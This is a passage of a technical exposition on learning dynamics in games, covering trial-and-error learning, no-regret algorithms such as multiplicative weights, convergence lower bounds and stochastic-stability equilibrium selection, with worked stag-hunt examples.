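| Hopeful | Plays the benchmark action | Becomes content with a higher benchmark payoff if the payoff is still up, content with the old one if it is back to normal, and watchful if it is now below the benchmark |
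| Watchful | Plays the benchmark action | Becomes discontent if the payoff is still down, content if it is back to normal, and hopeful if it is now above the benchmark |
| Discontent | Plays a random action | Sometimes becomes content, with the current action and payoff as benchmarks |

The hopeful and watchful moods keep a player from reacting to someone else's brief experiment. Suppose two content hunters are at (Hare, Hare), each with a benchmark payoff of 2. If one tries Stag, that hunter gets 0 and returns to Hare. The other gets 3 and becomes hopeful, but receives 2 again in the next round and is content with the old benchmark. The hunters move away from the equilibrium only after at least two experiments, made together or in close succession. For example, both might try Stag at once and get 4 each.

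Players leave a profile sooner if it is not an equilibrium. If a content hunter hunts stags while the other hunts hares, a single experiment with Hare raises the stag hunter's payoff from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.01, players therefore leave a non-equilibrium profile after on the order of 100 rounds, and an equilibrium after on the order of 10,000. The ratio between these times grows as ε shrinks, so players spend a larger share of their time at equilibria.

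Discontent players can find an equilibrium that no improving moves lead to. In the three-by-three game of the previous section, (T, L) gives each player 9, while (M, C), (M, R), (B, R) and (B, C) form a cycle with payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose both players are content at (M, C), and the column player tries R. This raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the row player's from 2 to 1. After two such rounds, the row player becomes discontent and plays at random. If the row player then chooses T twice in a row, the column player gets 0 both times and becomes discontent too. Both now play at random, so they can reach (T, L) and become content there.

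Discontent can spread in this way only if discontent players can affect the others. Young therefore assumes that the game is interdependent, meaning that every group that leaves someone out can change the payoff of at least one outsider. The change can be in either direction. If the group can only raise an outsider's payoff, it can do so for two rounds, which makes the outsider content with a higher benchmark, and then let the payoff fall back. After two rounds below that benchmark, the outsider becomes discontent. Every game without payoff ties is interdependent.

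Young proves that in every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, players are at a pure equilibrium in at least 99% of rounds, or any other chosen share below 100%, if ε is small enough. With two players, the game does not need to be interdependent. Young's three-player counterexample without interdependence has a third player whose payoff never changes. This player has no reason to become discontent or to switch, and may keep an action under which the other two can only cycle. The guarantee does not contradict Babichenko's theorems, because content players keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, so play never settles.

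Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, changed the trial and error learning rule for payoffs between 0 and 1. A content player who receives 1 stops experimenting, since no action can give a higher payoff. If some profile gives everyone 1, play almost surely reaches such a profile and stays there. In their version for random payoffs, each player repeats an action for a block of rounds, averages the payoffs and rounds the average to a coarse scale. Otherwise players would constantly mistake noise for a change in the others' behaviour.

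### Simpler payoff-based rules for weakly acyclic games

In a weakly acyclic game, players can reach an equilibrium by following improving moves, without spreading discontent. *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) gives a rule for these games that uses no moods. Each player has a baseline action and payoff, and experiments with a random action with probability ε. If the experiment yields more than the baseline payoff, that action and its payoff become the new baseline. Otherwise, the player returns to the baseline action. A player who did not experiment takes the latest payoff as the new baseline payoff. For any target probability below 1, a small enough ε ensures that play is at a pure equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late round. Johnston and colleagues point out that payoff-based rules of this kind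 therefore succeed in all but a small fraction of generic games with many players and a pure equilibrium.

If all players receive the same payoff, they can aim for the best equilibrium by changing their baseline action only when the payoff exceeds the highest they have ever received. The baseline payoff then never falls. In each round, the players choose a given best profile with probability at least (ε/k₁) · … · (ε/kₙ), where kᵢ is player i's number of actions, so they almost surely find one. That profile then stays their baseline, and all n players play it with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in each round. With ten players, ε = 0.01 and five actions each, this probability is at least 90%, but the bound on the average time to find a best profile is 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷ rounds.

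The players could also experiment less and less often. Marden and colleagues suggest ε = t^(−1/n) in round t, which makes the probability of playing a best profile approach 1. With ten players, ε falls to 0.1 after 10¹⁰ rounds and to 0.01 after 10²⁰.

Noisy payoffs are a problem for rules that compare single payoffs, because a lucky draw can look like an improvement. Marden and colleagues have a version for noisy payoffs in weakly acyclic games. According to Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, benchmark-based rules have dealt with noise by having all players synchronise their exploration, which requires some coordination. Chasparis's own rule avoids this. Each player keeps a mixed strategy and an aspiration level, which is a slowly moving average of past payoffs. The player usually draws an action from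 the mixed strategy, but with a small probability λ chooses uniformly at random. The strategy then shifts towards the chosen action:

new strategy = old strategy + s · φ · (chosen action − old strategy),

where s is a small step size and the chosen action counts as a strategy that puts probability 1 on it. The factor φ equals the payoff u if u is at least the aspiration level ρ. If not, φ is the larger of a small constant h and u − ζ(ρ − u), where ζ > 0 sets how strongly disappointment counts.

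Payoffs must be positive, so we can add 1 to each payoff in the stag hunt. Suppose a hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.5, with s = 0.1, ρ = 3, h = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5. If Stag pays 5, its probability rises to 0.75. If it pays only 1, φ is 0.1 and the probability rises to 0.505. Without the aspiration level, it would have risen to 0.55.

The rule reinforces every action a player tries, so players who never chose uniformly at random would eventually lock into a single profile, which might not be an equilibrium. Chasparis proves that in weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, if the step size and the noise are small enough, play spends nearly all its time near pure equilibria as λ approaches 0. The theorem requires bounded noise, so it does not cover occasional extreme payoffs.

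### How long players must search

Uncoupled players must learn about each other's payoffs through their actions, and each action conveys little information. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, proved that the number of bits players must exchange to reach a pure equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

The following game shows why. Ann and Bob play with m bystanders, who have two actions each and always receive 0. The bystanders' actions together form one of 2ᵐ codes. Ann and Bob each have a private list of codes, and each chooses Heads, Tails or Stop. If the other chooses Heads or Tails, Ann does best to match and Bob does best to differ, as in matching pennies. If the other chooses Stop, each does best to choose Stop when the current code is on their own list, and Heads otherwise. A profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when both choose Stop and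 the code is on both lists.

Finding an equilibrium therefore means finding a code that the lists share. By a standard theorem of communication complexity, two people with arbitrary lists must exchange a number of bits proportional to 2ᵐ to learn whether they have an entry in common, even if they are allowed to be wrong sometimes. Ann and Bob each have three actions, so each reveals less than 2 bits per round. If some rule reliably reached an equilibrium within t rounds whenever one existed, Ann and Bob could run it for t rounds and check whether they had found a shared code. So t must be at least proportional to 2ᵐ. Each additional bystander doubles this bound, and with 30 bystanders there are over a billion codes.

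The bound holds even for players who remember everything and see every action, so more memory does not help. Jaggard and colleagues' three-period rule needs at most about 27 · 2ᵐ rounds in this game, so no uncoupled rule can be faster by more than a constant factor. The bound comes from games with arbitrary payoffs, and players can be much faster in games with more structure, such as potential games.

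Simple learning rules can be slow even in favourable games. In *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, Arieli and Young (2016) write that rules that find equilibria by random search are very slow except in special cases, because they repeatedly search the whole strategy space. In their own model, large populations of agents move towards better replies in weakly acyclic games. They find that the time to come close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with population size if separate random shocks affect each agent's choices.

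## Using no-regret learning, and why it settles only at strict equilibria

Rules that search for a pure equilibrium depend on every player following them. A player who cannot count on that can use a no-regret rule, which secures the mixed maximin value in the long run whatever the others do. When all players use no-regret rules, each one's payoffs keep shifting as the others learn. Low regret alone does not determine where play goes, which depends on the particular rule. Most known results concern follow the regularized leader (FTRL).

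### Scores, regularizers and multiplicative weights

A player using FTRL keeps a score y(a) for every action a. If v(a) is the action's expected payoff against the others' current strategies, each round adds η · v(a) to its score, where η is the learning rate. A player who always chose the action with the highest score would be using fictitious play, and would switch abruptly whenever one score overtook another. FTRL smooths this choice with a regularizer h, a convex penalty that is smallest when all actions are equally likely. The player uses the mixed strategy x that maximises

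the sum over a of x(a) · y(a), minus h(x).

The best-known regularizer is the entropy penalty, the sum of x(a) · log x(a). At the maximum, y(a) − log x(a) − 1 must be the same for all actions, since otherwise the player could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Therefore x(a) is proportional to e^(y(a)). The resulting algorithm, also known as Hedge, is called multiplicative weights because each round multiplies the odds of action a against action b by e^(η(v(a) − v(b))).

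For k actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the standard bound on its regret after T rounds, which Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, restate for the whole family, is

(log k)/η + ηT.

A small η makes the player slow to leave the uniform mixture, and a large one makes the player overreact to recent rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best choice is η ≈ 0.008, which keeps the regret below 167, or 0.017 per round.

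### The stag hunt under multiplicative weights

If the other hunter chooses Stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for Stag and 2 + p for Hare, so each round multiplies a hunter's odds of choosing Stag by e^(η(3p − 2)). Suppose η = 1 and both hunters start with a 0.7 probability of choosing Stag. After one round, their odds rise from 2.33 to 2.33 · e^0.1 = 2.58, a probability of 0.721. The table continues this calculation and repeats it for two hunters who start at 0.6.

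| Round | Probability of Stag, starting at 0.7 | Probability of Stag, starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.322 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.910 | 0.034 |

If both hunters start with the same probability of playing Stag, they end up at (Stag, Stag) when that probability is above 2/3 and at (Hare, Hare) when it is below. At exactly 2/3 they would stay at the mixed equilibrium, but any small disturbance would send them to one of the other two.

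If the learning rate shrinks towards zero and we measure time in units of total learning, multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamic:

dx(a)/dt = x(a) · [v(a) − u(x)],

where u(x) is the player's current expected payoff. Biologists use the same equation for populations in which types that do better than average become more common. For hunters who choose Stag with probabilities x and y, it gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

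The two hunters need not start at the same probability. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) uses the fact that ⅔ log x + ⅓ log(1 − x), minus the same expression in y, stays constant along every path. It is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so it must also be zero on any path that ends there. Setting it to zero for x ≠ y gives the boundary between the two basins:

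x² + xy + y² = x + y.

The curve runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3). If one hunter starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, both end up hunting stags. If the other starts at 0.3 instead, both end up hunting hares. About 74% of all starting points lead to (Hare, Hare).

### What low regret guarantees by itself

When every player has low regret, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others keep to the distribution:

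E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action b of that player.

Average play is the distribution that gives each profile its average probability over all rounds so far. Under this distribution, a player's gain from committing to b equals the player's regret against b divided by the number of rounds T, so the gain goes to zero if average regret does. If regret grows like √T, the largest gain falls to ε after on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

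Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but players' actions in a coarse correlated equilibrium can be correlated, which allows some strange outcomes. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, adapt an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. The game is symmetric, and the table gives a player's payoff, with the other player's action at the top.

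| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the players choose (B, B) in half the rounds and (D, D) in the other half. Both earn 2/3 in every round, while the best fixed action, A or C, would have averaged 1/2, so their regret is negative. But A always earns 1/3 more than B, and C always earns 1/3 more than D, so play is never at an equilibrium. The players are not using maximin strategies either, since an even mixture of B and D guarantees only 1/6, while an even mixture of A and C guarantees 1/2.

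Players who use multiplicative weights would not behave like this. Each round multiplies their odds of playing B rather than A by e^(−η/3), so with η = 0.1 they almost never play B after 300 rounds. To find where they end up, we have to study the dynamic itself.

### Why mixed equilibria cannot attract play

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under continuous-time FTRL. They assume that players use all their best responses at every equilibrium, which is true in almost all games. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so in these games an equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict.

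Their proof tracks the players' scores instead of their strategies. Each player's scores grow at rates that depend only on the other players' strategies, so raising one of a player's own scores does not directly change how fast any of that player's scores grow. By Liouville's formula, a standard result on flows, a set of starting scores therefore keeps its volume as it moves, in any game.

A player's strategy depends only on the differences between their scores. In terms of these differences, an equilibrium in which everyone uses all their actions is a single point. If it were asymptotically stable, a whole neighbourhood of starting points would converge to it, so their volume would have to shrink. By contrast, play is close to a strict equilibrium whenever each player's equilibrium action outscores their other actions by enough. This region is unbounded, so a set of scores can keep moving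 further into it without losing volume.

In the stag hunt, we can describe each hunter by Stag's lead over Hare. Near the mixed equilibrium, the difference between the two hunters' leads shrinks at a rate of 2/3, and the sum of their deviations from equilibrium grows at the same rate. A small square of starting points therefore stretches in one direction as much as it shrinks in the other, and almost all of its points eventually move away from the equilibrium.

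At some equilibria, players randomise over only some of their actions. If the regularizer's slope becomes infinite as a probability falls to zero, as with the entropy penalty, an action with probability zero stays at zero. Flokas and colleagues can then restrict the game to the actions in use, where the equilibrium is fully mixed and the first argument applies. If the slope stays finite, as with half the sum of the squared probabilities, the unused actions reach probability zero in finite time, and the rest of the argument is similar.

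The conclusion depends on adding up all past payoffs. In smoothed best-response dynamics, players repeatedly take a small step towards a smoothed best response, and So and Ma show that these dynamics can settle close to certain mixed equilibria. The equilibrium must pass a separate stability test, and the step size can be at most proportional to the square of the amount of smoothing.

### Noisy payoffs and bandit feedback

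In practice, learners move in discrete steps and rarely know their expected payoffs. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, proved that the equivalence still holds in this setting, so in almost all games an equilibrium is stable and attracting under FTRL if and only if it is strict. Because an unlucky run of payoffs can drive play away from the equilibrium, "stable and attracting" here means that play starting close enough to the equilibrium stays close and converges to it with probability as near to 1 as one likes.

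The theorem covers players who learn what each action would have earned against the others' actual choices, and also players who see only their own payoff. The second group must estimate the payoffs of the actions they did not choose. They divide the payoff they received by the probability of the action they took, and count zero for every other action. A hunter who chooses Stag with probability 0.8 and receives 4 adds η · 5 to Stag's score and nothing to Hare's. The estimate for Stag is right on average, since 0.8 · 5 = 4. But if the hunter chooses Hare, with probability 0.2, and receives 3, the estimate for Hare is 15, and it would be larger still if the probability of choosing Hare were lower.

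To limit the variance of the estimates, players choose uniformly at random with a small probability ε. Both the learning rate and ε must fall over time, but not too fast. If the learning rate in round n is proportional to n^(−p) and ε to n^(−q), the exponents must satisfy p + q > 1, 2p − q > 1 and p ≤ 1. A common choice is p slightly above 2/3 and q slightly above 1/3.

Strict equilibria attract play because each player's equilibrium action is better than every other action by a fixed margin as long as the others stay close to equilibrium. While a hunter's partner chooses Stag with probability at least 0.9, Stag's expected payoff is at least 0.7 higher than Hare's, so its cumulative lead keeps growing. With suitable learning rates, the total effect of the noise stays bounded with high probability, while the lead from the margin grows without limit.

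At a mixed equilibrium, the actions being played have no payoff margin between them to counteract the noise. In the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, both actions have an average payoff of 8/3, but in any single round Stag yields either 1 more than Hare or 2 less. Each round therefore moves the hunter's strategy by an amount that does not shrink as play approaches equilibrium, so play cannot stay arbitrarily close with probability near 1, even for one round. This argument works for any learning rates and does not rely on volumes, which random jumps do not preserve.

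### Sets of actions that hold play

Some games have no strict equilibrium, and play may settle within a smaller part of the game without converging to a point. Suppose we select some actions for each player. The selection is closed under better replies if, whenever the other players use only selected actions, every unselected action gives a player a lower payoff than every selected one. A selection of one action per player is closed exactly when it is a strict equilibrium, and the selection of all actions is always closed.

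Boone and Mertikopoulos state that, under FTRL and several variants with a regularizer like entropy, the mixtures of a selection are stable and attracting if and only if the selection is closed under better replies. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) point out a technical gap in the proof of this result, about whether convergence holds from every nearby starting point. They prove the equivalence for continuous-time FTRL, with or without noise.

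We can apply the test to a game from an earlier section:

| | C | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

The strict equilibrium (T, L) is closed under better replies, but so is the set where the row player uses M or B and the column player uses C or R. Against C or R, T gives the row player 0, while M and B give at least 1. Against M or B, L likewise gives the column player 0, while C and R give at least 1. Players who start close to this set therefore move closer to it. They keep playing a version of matching pennies for an average payoff of 1.5 each, and the probability that they play (T, L), which has a payoff of 9, goes to zero.

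The condition works because, if the selection is closed, every outside action's score falls further and further behind the scores of all the selected actions, so its probability goes to zero. If the selection is not closed, some profile within it gives an outside action at least as high a payoff as a selected one. If play starts near that profile, the outside action's score does not fall behind, so nothing pushes its probability to zero.

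The regularizer determines how quickly the outside actions disappear. Their scores fall behind in proportion to s, the sum of the learning rates so far, and the regularizer turns this lag into a probability. The table shows the probability of the worse of two actions for two sizes of lag. It also shows Boone and Mertikopoulos's bound on the distance from the selection, where c is a positive constant.

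| Regularizer | Lag of 1 | Lag of 10 | Distance after total learning s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 27% | 0.005% | proportional to e^(−cs) |
| Euclidean, ½ · sum of x(a)² | 0 | 0 | zero after finitely many rounds |
| Tsallis, −4 · sum of √x(a) | 34% | 2.8% | proportional to 1/(c + s)² |

These bounds hold with high probability from suitable starting scores, even with bandit feedback. At a constant learning rate, s grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so multiplicative weights converges geometrically. The Tsallis regularizer gives the slowest convergence of these regularizers, but it has advantages for a single player with bandit feedback. *Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games* (2024) gives a variant of FTRL that converges to strict equilibria faster than any geometric rate, also with bandit feedback.

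### Random shocks and pure equilibria

The results so far describe play near an equilibrium. Cauvin and colleagues study play from any starting point when random shocks continually disturb the players' scores. In any game, however weak the shocks, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and does so repeatedly.

Suppose a player's two actions always have the same payoff, and in each round both scores receive independent shocks with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 14. Under multiplicative weights, a difference of 4.6 gives one action a probability of 99%, so by then there is about a 75% chance that the player is at least this close to a pure strategy. Without the shocks, the player would still choose each action with equal probability.

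Cauvin and colleagues prove that if noisy FTRL converges, its limit must be a pure equilibrium. If it settled at any other pure profile, some player would have a better action whose score advantage grew in proportion to the time t. The total effect of the shocks grows only on the order of √t, so the player would eventually shift to the better action. Noisy FTRL therefore cannot converge in a game without a pure equilibrium.

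One of their simulated games is Entry Deterrence, in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent decides whether to fight. Without noise, about half of the starting points lead to states that are not pure, and none do when noise is added. In the usual version of this game, the incumbent's choice does not affect payoffs if the other firm stays out. The scores of the incumbent's two actions then stop moving apart while it is still randomising. Noise keeps the scores drifting until the incumbent plays one action almost all the time.

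Whether noise leads players to equilibria depends on how it enters the process. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with two older population models, which reduce to the same replicator dynamic when there is no noise. If individuals imitate each other and the noise is strong enough, every pure profile becomes stable and attracting in any game, even if it is not an equilibrium. If random shocks affect how fast the types reproduce, a pure profile that is not an equilibrium can also become stable. Among these models, noise leads to equilibria only in FTRL, where it enters the players' accumulated payoffs.

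### Convergence in potential games

In a potential game, FTRL with a small enough learning rate never lowers the expected value of the potential, even if all players update at once. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved in 2009 that continuous-time multiplicative weights converges to equilibrium in congestion games from almost every starting point, and that for almost all congestion costs the limit is pure. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves that, with the Euclidean regularizer, continuous-time FTRL converges to an equilibrium in every finite potential game, though not necessarily to a pure one. It also constructs a smooth function, not the potential of such a game, on which FTRL keeps improving forever but never gets close to a point where no small change would help.

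Even in finite games, FTRL can be extremely slow because it weights old payoffs as much as new ones. Suppose a hunter's partner hunts hares for 100 rounds and then switches to stags for good. Hare's total payoff grows by 2 points more than Stag's in each of the first 100 rounds, giving Hare a lead of 200. After the switch, Stag gains 1 point on Hare per round, so catching up takes another 200 rounds, whatever the learning rate.

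Anagnostides and colleagues string such delays together in a two-player game with equal payoffs and m actions each. Profiles with successively higher payoffs form a spiral path through the payoff table, and each step changes one player's action. Whenever play reaches a new profile, the next action on the path has been falling behind in total payoff since the start and has to catch up, so the delays grow longer. The number of rounds needed to come close to an equilibrium grows at least like 2^(c · m log m) for some constant c > 0. This holds for all the usual regularizers, even with a decreasing learning rate.

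They also show that the number of rounds fictitious play takes can be doubly exponential in the number of players. Projected gradient ascent, which steps from the current strategy rather than from the accumulated scores, comes within ε of an equilibrium in on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Projected gradient ascent is the better choice when finding an equilibrium of a potential game matters more than protection against other players.

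### Cycles and chaos at large learning rates

A large learning rate can make players overshoot. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two players who each choose one of two lines. A line's cost to each user is half the number of players using it. If the other player chooses line 1 with probability x, line 1 costs a player x − ½ more than line 2 on average, so with learning rate η, each round multiplies the player's odds of choosing line 1 by e^(η(½ − x)).

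Suppose both players start with the same strategy and η = 10. From almost every such start, both end up alternating between choosing line 1 with probability 0.145 and choosing it with probability 0.855, because both shift toward the line that was less crowded in the last round. For η up to 8, players who start with the same strategy settle at the mixed equilibrium, where each chooses either line half the time.

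This cycle depends on the players being exactly alike. If one starts at 0.20 and the other at 0.21, the difference grows, and after six updates one chooses line 1 with probability 0.003 and the other with probability 0.998. They have nearly reached a pure equilibrium, with one player on each line. Two copies of a program that start from the same settings and receive expected payoffs would not separate.

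If the lines have different costs and η = 40, identical players can also have a cycle of length three. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. Palaiopanos and colleagues avoid this by having players multiply each action's probability by 1 − ε · cost, where ε is now the learning rate, and then rescale. The potential then improves in every round until play stops changing, in every congestion game and for any constant ε that keeps these factors positive. If the points where play can stop are isolated and all actions start with positive probability, the limit is an equilibrium.

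When a large population chooses between two routes and everyone learns the same way, one strategy describes them all, so there are no small differences between them to break up a cycle. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) shows that, with a fixed learning rate and a regularizer like entropy, learning becomes chaotic in almost all such games with linear costs once traffic is heavy enough. More traffic increases the cost differences, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) finds that letting the population raise and lower its learning rate in response to regret does not remove the chaos.

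## Predicting which pure equilibrium is reached when there are several

Two hunters who use multiplicative weights in the stag hunt end up at (Stag, Stag) or (Hare, Hare), depending on where they start. If players keep making occasional mistakes, play keeps moving between the equilibria, and the long-run share of time it spends at each no longer depends on the start. Foster and Young (1990), Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) developed a way to predict these shares. An action profile is stochastically stable if its long-run share of rounds does not approach zero as the probability of a mistake, ε, goes to zero.

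### Counting mistakes

Suppose two hunters use adaptive play. Each best-responds to a random sample of 10 remembered rounds, but with probability ε chooses an action at random. Stag is the best response only if the other hunter chose it at least 7 times in the sample. Play can therefore leave (Stag, Stag) once one hunter has chosen Hare by mistake 4 times and the other samples all 4 of those rounds. Leaving (Hare, Hare) takes 7 mistaken choices of Stag. The time before play leaves grows like 1/ε⁴ at (Stag, Stag) and 1/ε⁷ at (Hare, Hare), so halving ε multiplies it by about 16 at (Stag, Stag) and 128 at (Hare, Hare). As ε shrinks, play spends nearly all its time at (Hare, Hare), so that is the only stochastically stable profile.

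This requires a sample of at least two rounds. If the hunters respond to only one round, a single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, so both are stochastically stable.

(Hare, Hare) is also the risk-dominant equilibrium. When a symmetric two-by-two game has two strict equilibria in which both players choose the same action, the risk-dominant one is the equilibrium whose action is the best response to an opponent who picks each action half the time. Against such an opponent, the average payoff is 2 for Stag and 2.5 for Hare. Young showed that uniform mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria.

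Which equilibrium is selected can change if players care about risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a large population in which agents revise their actions one at a time. An action is selected if fewer than half of the others must use it before it becomes a best response. For hunters who maximise their average payoff, Stag becomes a best response once 2/3 of the others hunt stags. For risk-seeking hunters who maximise the average of e^(u/2), where u is the payoff, the threshold is only 37%, so the population ends up hunting stags. For risk-averse hunters who minimise the average of e^(−u), the threshold is about 96%.

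If half of a large population is risk-seeking and the other half has the second of these risk attitudes, the risk-seekers can hunt stags while the others hunt hares, and nobody wants to switch. The average payoff is then 2.25, compared with 4 if everyone hunted stags. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives conditions under which a polarised equilibrium of this kind is the only stochastically stable one.

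With more than two equilibria, it is not enough to compare how hard each one is to leave. Suppose a game has equilibria A, B and C, and moving between them takes the following numbers of mistakes:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from A** | – | 2 | 6 |
| **from B** | 1 | – | 6 |
| **from C** | 3 | 4 | – |

For each equilibrium, we choose one move out of each of the others so that all routes lead to it and the total number of mistakes is as small as possible. For A, the moves B → A and C → A take 1 + 3 = 4 mistakes. For B, the moves A → B and C → A take 5. For C, the moves B → A and A → C take 7. Young proved that the equilibria with the smallest total are the stochastically stable ones, so play spends nearly all its time at A. C is the hardest to leave, but play is rarely there because it is also very hard to reach.

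### How the answer depends on the mistakes

The prediction can change if mistakes are not uniform. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites a proof by Bergin and Lipman that suitably chosen mistake probabilities can select any stable state of the dynamic without mistakes. In the stag hunt with samples of 10, suppose that hunters make mistakes with probability ε² at (Stag, Stag) and ε at (Hare, Hare). The probability of leaving (Stag, Stag) is then of order ε⁸, while that of leaving (Hare, Hare) is still of order ε⁷, so (Stag, Stag) is selected.

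In log-linear learning, mistakes are rarer the more they cost. One randomly chosen player at a time picks a new action, choosing action b with probability proportional to

e^(uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)/τ),

where a small τ means few mistakes. In a potential game, the long-run share of each profile a is proportional to e^(Φ(a)/τ). To see why, compare two profiles that differ in one player's action. The ratio of the probabilities of moving one way and the other is e raised to the difference in that player's payoffs, divided by τ. The potential differs by the same amount, so with these shares play moves equally often in both directions. As τ falls to zero, the profiles with the highest potential take up all the time, as *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states.

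The stag hunt's potential is 2 at (Hare, Hare) and 1 at (Stag, Stag), so log-linear learning also selects (Hare, Hare). The table gives the long-run shares and the average number of rounds that play takes to get from one equilibrium to the other:

| τ | Share at (Hare, Hare) | Share at (Stag, Stag) | Rounds from Stag to Hare | Rounds from Hare to Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 12% | 18 | 120 |
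| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 300 | 44,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 44,000 | 970 million |

At τ = 0.1, hunters who start at (Stag, Stag) will probably still be there after 10,000 rounds, even though the theory predicts (Hare, Hare). A prediction based on very rare mistakes is therefore of little use for a short training run. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Ellison for the same point about random errors, but adds that switches can be much faster if play can move between equilibria in small steps.

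*Long-run behavior of games with many players* points out that when a game has many players, mistakes must be extremely rare for play to be at the predicted profile often. If 1,000 players each deviate independently in 1% of rounds, they all play the predicted profile in only 0.004% of rounds.

Log-linear learning also requires players to know the payoff each of their actions would give against the others' current actions. The theorem does not apply if the game has no potential function. Even when it does apply, log-linear learning may select an equilibrium that gives every player a lower payoff than another equilibrium would, as in the stag hunt.

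### Selection in typical large games

Stochastic stability is much easier to calculate in connected games. A single mistake at a strict equilibrium leads to a profile that is not an equilibrium, because the player who made it would gain by switching back. Because the game is connected, best responses can then lead to any equilibrium without further mistakes. Johnston and colleagues point out that the difficulty of moving from one equilibrium to another is therefore just the difficulty of the first mistake. We can select the equilibrium that is hardest to leave and ignore the routes between equilibria. Newton and Sawa (2026) call this the one-shot property.

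They show that the property holds in almost all large games that have a convention. Different dynamics therefore select equilibria with different welfare properties in typical games with many players. *Conventions & social choice in large games* (Newton, 2024) describes the form of the results: for almost all games, an outcome is stochastically stable under a given behavioural rule if and only if a given social choice rule would choose it.

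When players best-respond to the last round with inertia and all mistakes are equally likely, a single mistake can be enough to leave any pure equilibrium of a connected game, so all of them are stochastically stable. If mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, the dynamic selects the equilibrium where the smallest loss from a mistake is largest. In the stag hunt this is (Hare, Hare), where a mistake loses 2, compared with 1 at (Stag, Stag).

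If players make fewer mistakes when their current payoff is higher, the worst-off player is the most likely to upset an equilibrium, so the dynamic selects the equilibrium whose worst-off player gets the most. In the stag hunt, this is (Stag, Stag). If each extra point of payoff divides the mistake rate by ten, the hunters make mistakes a hundredth as often at (Stag, Stag) as at (Hare, Hare).

The learning rule in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) also favours equilibria with a high minimum payoff. Its example is a game in which two players choose between opera and football:

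| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The lowest payoff is 1 in both pure equilibria and 2/3 in the mixed one, so the players are usually at one of the pure equilibria. But the rule lets each player transform their payoffs before using them. If the second player subtracts 0.1 from each of their own payoffs, the lowest payoff falls to 0.9 at (Opera, Opera) and stays at 1 at (Football, Football). The players then spend most of their time at (Football, Football), which the second player prefers.

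### Selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff

Pradelski and Young (2012), in *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, give a completely uncoupled rule that selects a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff in every generic game that has a pure equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it selects (Stag, Stag), with a total payoff of 8, over (Hare, Hare), with a total of 4. The theorem applies because the game has no payoff ties and each hunter's action affects the other's payoff.

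Pradelski and Young's rule uses the four moods of trial-and-error learning but changes the probability that players accept a new action. A content player who finds a better action adopts it with a probability that rises with the gain. A discontent player settles on their current action with probability ε^F(u), where F falls as the payoff u rises. They intend the rule for engineered systems and do not claim that people learn this way.

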